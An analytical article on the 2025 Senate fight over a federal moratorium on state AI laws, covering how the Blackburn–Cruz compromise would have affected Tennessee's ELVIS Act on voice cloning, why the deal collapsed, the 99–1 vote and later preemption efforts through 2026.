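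Her claim against the company that sold the voice cloner would have been less secure. The ELVIS Act's clause on tools imposes liability for distributing "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology", and civil liability was among the requirements the moratorium would have stopped states from placing on AI systems. The moratorium's exemption would have saved the claim only if Tennessee law treated comparable non-AI tools the same way. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the Act's clause "squarely targeted" the people responsible for AI models and platforms.

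The singer could answer that the clause also covers products without AI, such as an electronic keyboard that plays recorded fragments of her voice. The company would reply that hardly anyone sells such keyboards and that the legislature was thinking of AI. Haykel saw the same difficulty in a Maine law on facial recognition, which a court might read as covering every kind of facial recognition or as regulating only AI in practice. The singer seems to have the better argument, because the exemption compares how the law treats different systems, not how many of each are on sale. But she could have lost, so Cruz had no basis for promising that the Act would be unaffected "in any way".

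It is uncertain whether a private lawsuit counts as a state enforcing its law. The moratorium's reference to civil liability suggests that the drafters thought it did. Any company sued this way would have had good reason to raise the moratorium as a defence.

If the company had won that argument under the House text, a prosecutor might still have charged it with a misdemeanour, which carries up to 11 months and 29 days in jail, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The singer would have had to persuade the court that the criminal exemption preserved the whole clause to keep her own lawsuit. The Senate text offered no such fallback, but by Cruz's account it bound Tennessee only if the state accepted new federal money. Governor Lee might well have refused the money. On 27 June he joined 16 other Republican governors in asking congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, Privacy Daily reported.

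### Later attempts at preemption

After the Senate removed the moratorium, Chilson told Reason that Congress still had to establish a federal framework. Cruz promised to bring the idea back, and in November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. Democrats objected in a letter, released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), that listed the ELVIS Act first among its examples of state AI laws. The attempt produced no law. No text appears to have surfaced, so it is unclear whether voice and likeness laws would have been exempt.

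President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to BEAD money not needed for building networks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the order and urged Congress to make a national policy permanent. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, and its allies asked for temporary preemption and said existing laws would continue to apply.

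In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both the order and this framework but mentions no exemption for voice and likeness laws and no federal action against such a law. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the state replaced in May before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override parts of laws like Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws, so the order alone could not have removed the singer's claims.

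Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a narrower proposal in June 2026. Their draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on using or deploying them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft had no reported exemption for voice and likeness, but the ELVIS Act probably did not need one, because uploading a fake song is a use of AI and selling a voice cloner looks more like deployment than development.

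Musicians still stood to lose from the draft. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Human Artistry Campaign had defended laws of that kind in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act, a later bill from the same two sponsors, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. None of these covers voice cloning, and the bill preserves generally applicable laws and rules for people who deploy or use AI. On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed also preserving any state law more protective than the bill. As of early December, Congress has not enacted any general preemption of state AI laws, and Democrats will take control of the House in January.

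## The Blackburn–Cruz compromise, its collapse and the 99–1 vote

In the last week of June 2025, Blackburn bargained with Cruz over the moratorium while also trying to get rid of it. On 25 June she joined fellow Republicans Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky in asking Thune to take it out of the bill. She also privately sent Cruz a proposal to pause state regulation for two years instead of ten. As Axios reported on 26 June, her version would have exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, as well as civil torts and laws on children's online safety. Blackburn and Cruz could not agree, and on 27 June her office announced that she would offer an amendment to strike the moratorium.

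Blackburn's vote mattered because the count was close. Axios expected every Democrat to oppose the moratorium, so four Republicans would be enough to remove it. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the moratorium's most ardent opponents. If Cruz won over Blackburn and nobody else switched, the Senate would split 50–50, and an amendment fails on a tie.

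On Sunday 29 June, Cruz persuaded Blackburn to accept a compromise, which lasted about a day. They agreed on a five-year moratorium with exemptions for state laws on children's online safety and on name, image and likeness. Blackburn dropped her amendment and said she was "pleased" that Cruz would exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to Axios. She may also have wanted to help her Kids Online Safety Act. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reported that she thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance the bill.

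### What the deal exempted

The deal kept the exemption for generally applicable laws and added a list of examples, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* reproduces. The list included laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, "rights of publicity" and "protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness", and ended with "a body of common law", or law built up through judges' rulings. A condition followed the list: "that may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, to carry out the law's broader purpose.

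The ELVIS Act's safety depended on whether that condition applied to the whole list or only to common law. Arnold and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an answer at 9:55 that Sunday night. They thought the condition applied to the whole list, because a comma separated it from the items before it. In the phrase "cars, vans and motorcycles made in Japan", "made in Japan" might describe only the motorcycles. A comma after "motorcycles" makes it more likely to describe all three vehicles. They also thought this reading made more sense because common law is so general that it would rarely burden AI more than anything else.

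The copy of the clause in Cantwell's press release has no comma at that point, but it is probably not an exact transcript, because it has "purpose" where Arnold and Bullock and the R Street Institute both quote "purposes". Their reading also does not depend entirely on the comma. The condition ends by referring to the purpose of "the law or regulation", which repeats the clause's opening words and fits a publicity statute better than common law.

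If the condition applied to the whole list, Tennessee's law had to pass the burden test to be exempt. Arnold and Bullock expected it to fail because AI companies would bear almost all of its effects. EPIC (2025), the privacy group that Alan Butler runs, was a little more cautious, writing that states "arguably" still could not enforce such laws.

Thierer read the deal differently. He wrote for the R Street Institute that it "simply adds a few specific mentions" of laws the exemption already covered, although he acknowledged that critics were debating the closing words. His side could add that Congress would be unlikely to name voice protection as exempt and then withdraw the exemption in the same sentence. That is reasonable, but the list would have had an effect even on Arnold and Bullock's reading, because it would have settled that a publicity law counts as generally applicable and left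 only the burden in dispute.

A better defence of the ELVIS Act relies on the word "disproportionate". Arnold and Bullock compared the law's burden on AI with its burden on everyone else, but the clause links the burden to the law's purpose. A court could therefore have asked whether Tennessee demanded more of AI companies than it needed to protect people's voices. The Act would do well on that test, since it requires only that they get the person's consent. However, "undue" already seems to cover excessive demands, and courts usually try to give each word in a statute its own meaning.

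The Nashville singer's claim against the customer who uploaded the fake song would probably have survived the deal. Thierer read the deal as exempting it by name. Under Arnold and Bullock's reading, the customer would have had to show that making him pay for the song put a disproportionate burden on AI, even though he would have been liable whether or not he had used AI. The one danger was that the clause exempted "a law or regulation" rather than individual provisions, so a court that judged the Act as a whole and found that it mostly burdened AI companies might have suspended this claim along with the rest.

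Only her claim against the company that sold the voice cloner was at risk. Thierer's reading would have saved it, but on the other reading she could easily have lost, because almost every product designed to reproduce one person's voice runs on AI. She could not have fallen back on Tennessee common law either, because both readings applied the burden test to it. The AFL-CIO objected to this, calling the deal "dangerously worse" than the ten-year version.

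Cruz had insisted that the earlier text did not affect the ELVIS Act at all. His compromise finally mentioned voices, but it also gave companies a new defence. Arnold and Bullock expected "significant litigation" over the burden test and thought companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. A little-known singer or small label might have given up long before a court decided what "disproportionate" meant.

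### How music groups responded

No music organisation appears to have publicly welcomed the deal. Those who praised it included the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group that favoured the moratorium, in *Blackburn-Cruz ‘AI Moratorium’ compromise is a win for tech consumers*.

Songwriters of North America opposed the compromise in a letter to senators on 30 June. Writing for the group, McAnally (2025) argued that any moratorium would weaken "existing and future essential protections for creators" and called the provision "far too tech industry-friendly". The letter did not mention the ELVIS Act or the burden test. McAnally complained that AI companies were imitating songwriters' styles and using their songs without consent or payment. An exemption for voice and likeness would not have helped with either problem, so songwriters had reason to reject the deal however well it was drafted.

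The same was true of anyone who, like the Human Artistry Campaign, wanted AI companies to disclose their training material. Cantwell's release listed California's disclosure law among those the deal would block. The long list also included chatbot warnings and decades-old rules on automated phone calls, but not the ELVIS Act.

More than 130 organisations signed another letter to the Senate on 30 June. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, was the first signatory, and most of the others worked on child safety, consumer protection or technology. Four were music groups: the Future of Music Coalition, the Music Artists Coalition, the Music Workers Alliance and the Society of Composers & Lyricists. The Human Artistry Campaign, the RIAA and the American Federation of Musicians did not sign. The signatories argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail the burden test because Tennessee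 had written it in response to AI.

After the vote, Mitch Glazier of the RIAA applauded Blackburn and Cantwell for their "persistent leadership" and criticised the "shortsighted, zero-sum game thinking from some tech companies". He did not mention that Blackburn had agreed to a five-year moratorium two days earlier. In a statement to Music Business Worldwide, quoted in *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*, the Human Artistry Campaign thanked both senators for their "steadfast support", although Blackburn had wavered that week.

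### Why Blackburn changed her mind

Blackburn announced her withdrawal from the compromise at about 8 p.m. on Monday 30 June. In her statement, which Hendrix (2025) reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that she again cited "problems with the language" the next day.

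This fits the events since Sunday night. According to Transformer, various advocacy groups picked up Arnold and Bullock's analysis on Monday and passed it to Senate leaders. Transformer concluded that Blackburn was willing to compromise while she thought the deal exempted laws protecting children and creators, and backed out when she learned that it did not. Her two-year proposal supports this conclusion, since it asked Cruz to exempt existing state laws and Axios's description of it mentions no burden test.

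But Blackburn had negotiated the text, so she or her staff had presumably seen the condition before she welcomed the deal. She also objected to more than the wording, saying that until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, "we can't block states ..." That position would rule out any moratorium, including the one she had accepted the day before. The drafting problem was real, but it may also have given her a respectable reason to abandon a deal that had become unpopular.

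Child-safety groups helped make the compromise unpopular. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the new text without its input and released it late at night, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. If Blackburn had made the deal partly to help the Kids Online Safety Act, as Politico reported, opposition from children's advocates removed much of its value to her. The two laws she named in her statement were about children and privacy, and she did not mention the NO FAKES Act.

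The evidence that artists influenced Senator Marsha Blackburn comes mostly from her own words. Her statement mentioned "creators", and on the Senate floor she praised the states for "protecting our entertainers" while Congress failed to legislate on deepfakes. In her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she spoke of protecting "Tennessee creators and precious children". Artists clearly shaped the terms she wanted from Cruz, but it is harder to show that they changed her mind on Monday. The songwriters' letter went out that day, but neither Transformer nor the most detailed account of the day mentions any music organisation.

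*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, credits Steve Bannon and Mike Davis with the compromise's collapse. Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, hosts *War Room*, a programme popular with the president's supporters. Davis, a lawyer, runs the Article III Project, a conservative group. At 8 a.m. on Monday, Davis phoned Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of the show, telling him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". After Davis went off the air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn. By his account, he promised her his audience's support and told her, "don't think you have to compromise".

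At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal. A Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it, and Blackburn did not confirm her withdrawal for another two hours. An hour later she filed her own amendment to strike the moratorium, with Cantwell as co-sponsor.

Bannon clearly had access to Blackburn, but hearing of her decision early does not show that he caused it, and her spokeswoman disputed that he had persuaded her. Davis said that 3,000 listeners had contacted their senators 9,000 times, but that is an average of only 90 contacts per senator, which is not a large number. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, agreed that events "basically" went as they described.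 These people were well placed to follow the votes, but less well placed to know why Blackburn made her decision.

Bannon and Davis also used the artists' argument. They told listeners that the moratorium had a loophole that would remove legal protections for "kids and content creators", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Arnold and Bullock had made much the same point the night before, so the pressure on Blackburn is hard to separate from the legal analysis behind it.

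Republican state officials probably had more influence on the wider vote than on Blackburn's reversal. Besides the 17 governors who wrote on 27 June, 37 state attorneys general had asked senators to drop the moratorium, by Nguyen's count. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Arkansas governor who led the governors' letter, credited Blackburn with "leading the charge", and Tennessee's attorney general, Skrmetti, also thanked her. But Blackburn had made the deal two days after the governors wrote, when she already knew their position. They may have complained again privately on Monday, but there is no public evidence that they did.

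### How 51 votes became 99

Blackburn's withdrawal left the Senate tied at 50–50 by Nguyen's count, with Hawley and Paul joining her and the Democrats. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on to Blackburn's amendment, which gave it a majority. Cruz had not given up, and told a reporter, "The night is young."

Cruz was hoping for help from Trump, who he said had called the deal "a terrific agreement". Supporters of the moratorium expected a public endorsement from Trump, rumoured for 1 a.m., which could have brought some Republicans back. Davis told Nguyen that he had urged people in the administration to stay out of it. No statement came, and by 3 a.m. it was becoming clear that none would.

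Cruz began speaking on the Senate floor at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). He withdrew the compromise, blamed "outside interests" for its failure and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported. Voting opened at 4:09, and at 4:24 the Senate adopted her amendment, number 2814, by 99 to 1.

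Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing it, and he opposed the whole bill, so his vote is weak evidence that he supported the moratorium. Once Cruz had given up on the moratorium, the other Republicans had nothing to gain from defending it on the record, and several of their own governors wanted it removed. In the next vote, 13 minutes later, the Senate divided along party lines again and rejected an amendment on wind and solar power 47 to 53.

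The senators never voted on the five-year deal. Cruz had withdrawn it, so they voted to remove the ten-year version, which some of them might have disliked more. He said the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. That seems too confident, because Collins, Johnson, Hawley and Paul could have defeated it without her, though nobody knows whether all four would have voted that way. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said that hours earlier "it looked like the moratorium might have survived." The Senate was probably close to evenly divided on the deal, and the vote was 99–1 mainly because Cruz's side gave up so quickly.

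The Senate passed H.R. 1 without the moratorium shortly after noon, 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The House agreed on 3 July and Trump signed the bill the next day, according to Inside Privacy.

### The NO FAKES Act after the break with Cruz

Blackburn risked losing Cruz's help with her own bills when she abandoned the deal, and one of them, the NO FAKES Act, has stalled. Raw Story, drawing on Politico, described Cruz's objection to it in September 2026 as part of a feud that went back to the collapsed deal.

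Revenge is too simple an explanation for Cruz's free speech objection, which he might well have raised even if he and Blackburn had never fallen out. If he had wanted to punish her, he could have opposed the bill in committee three months earlier. He had also blocked another AI bill in the same way the day before.
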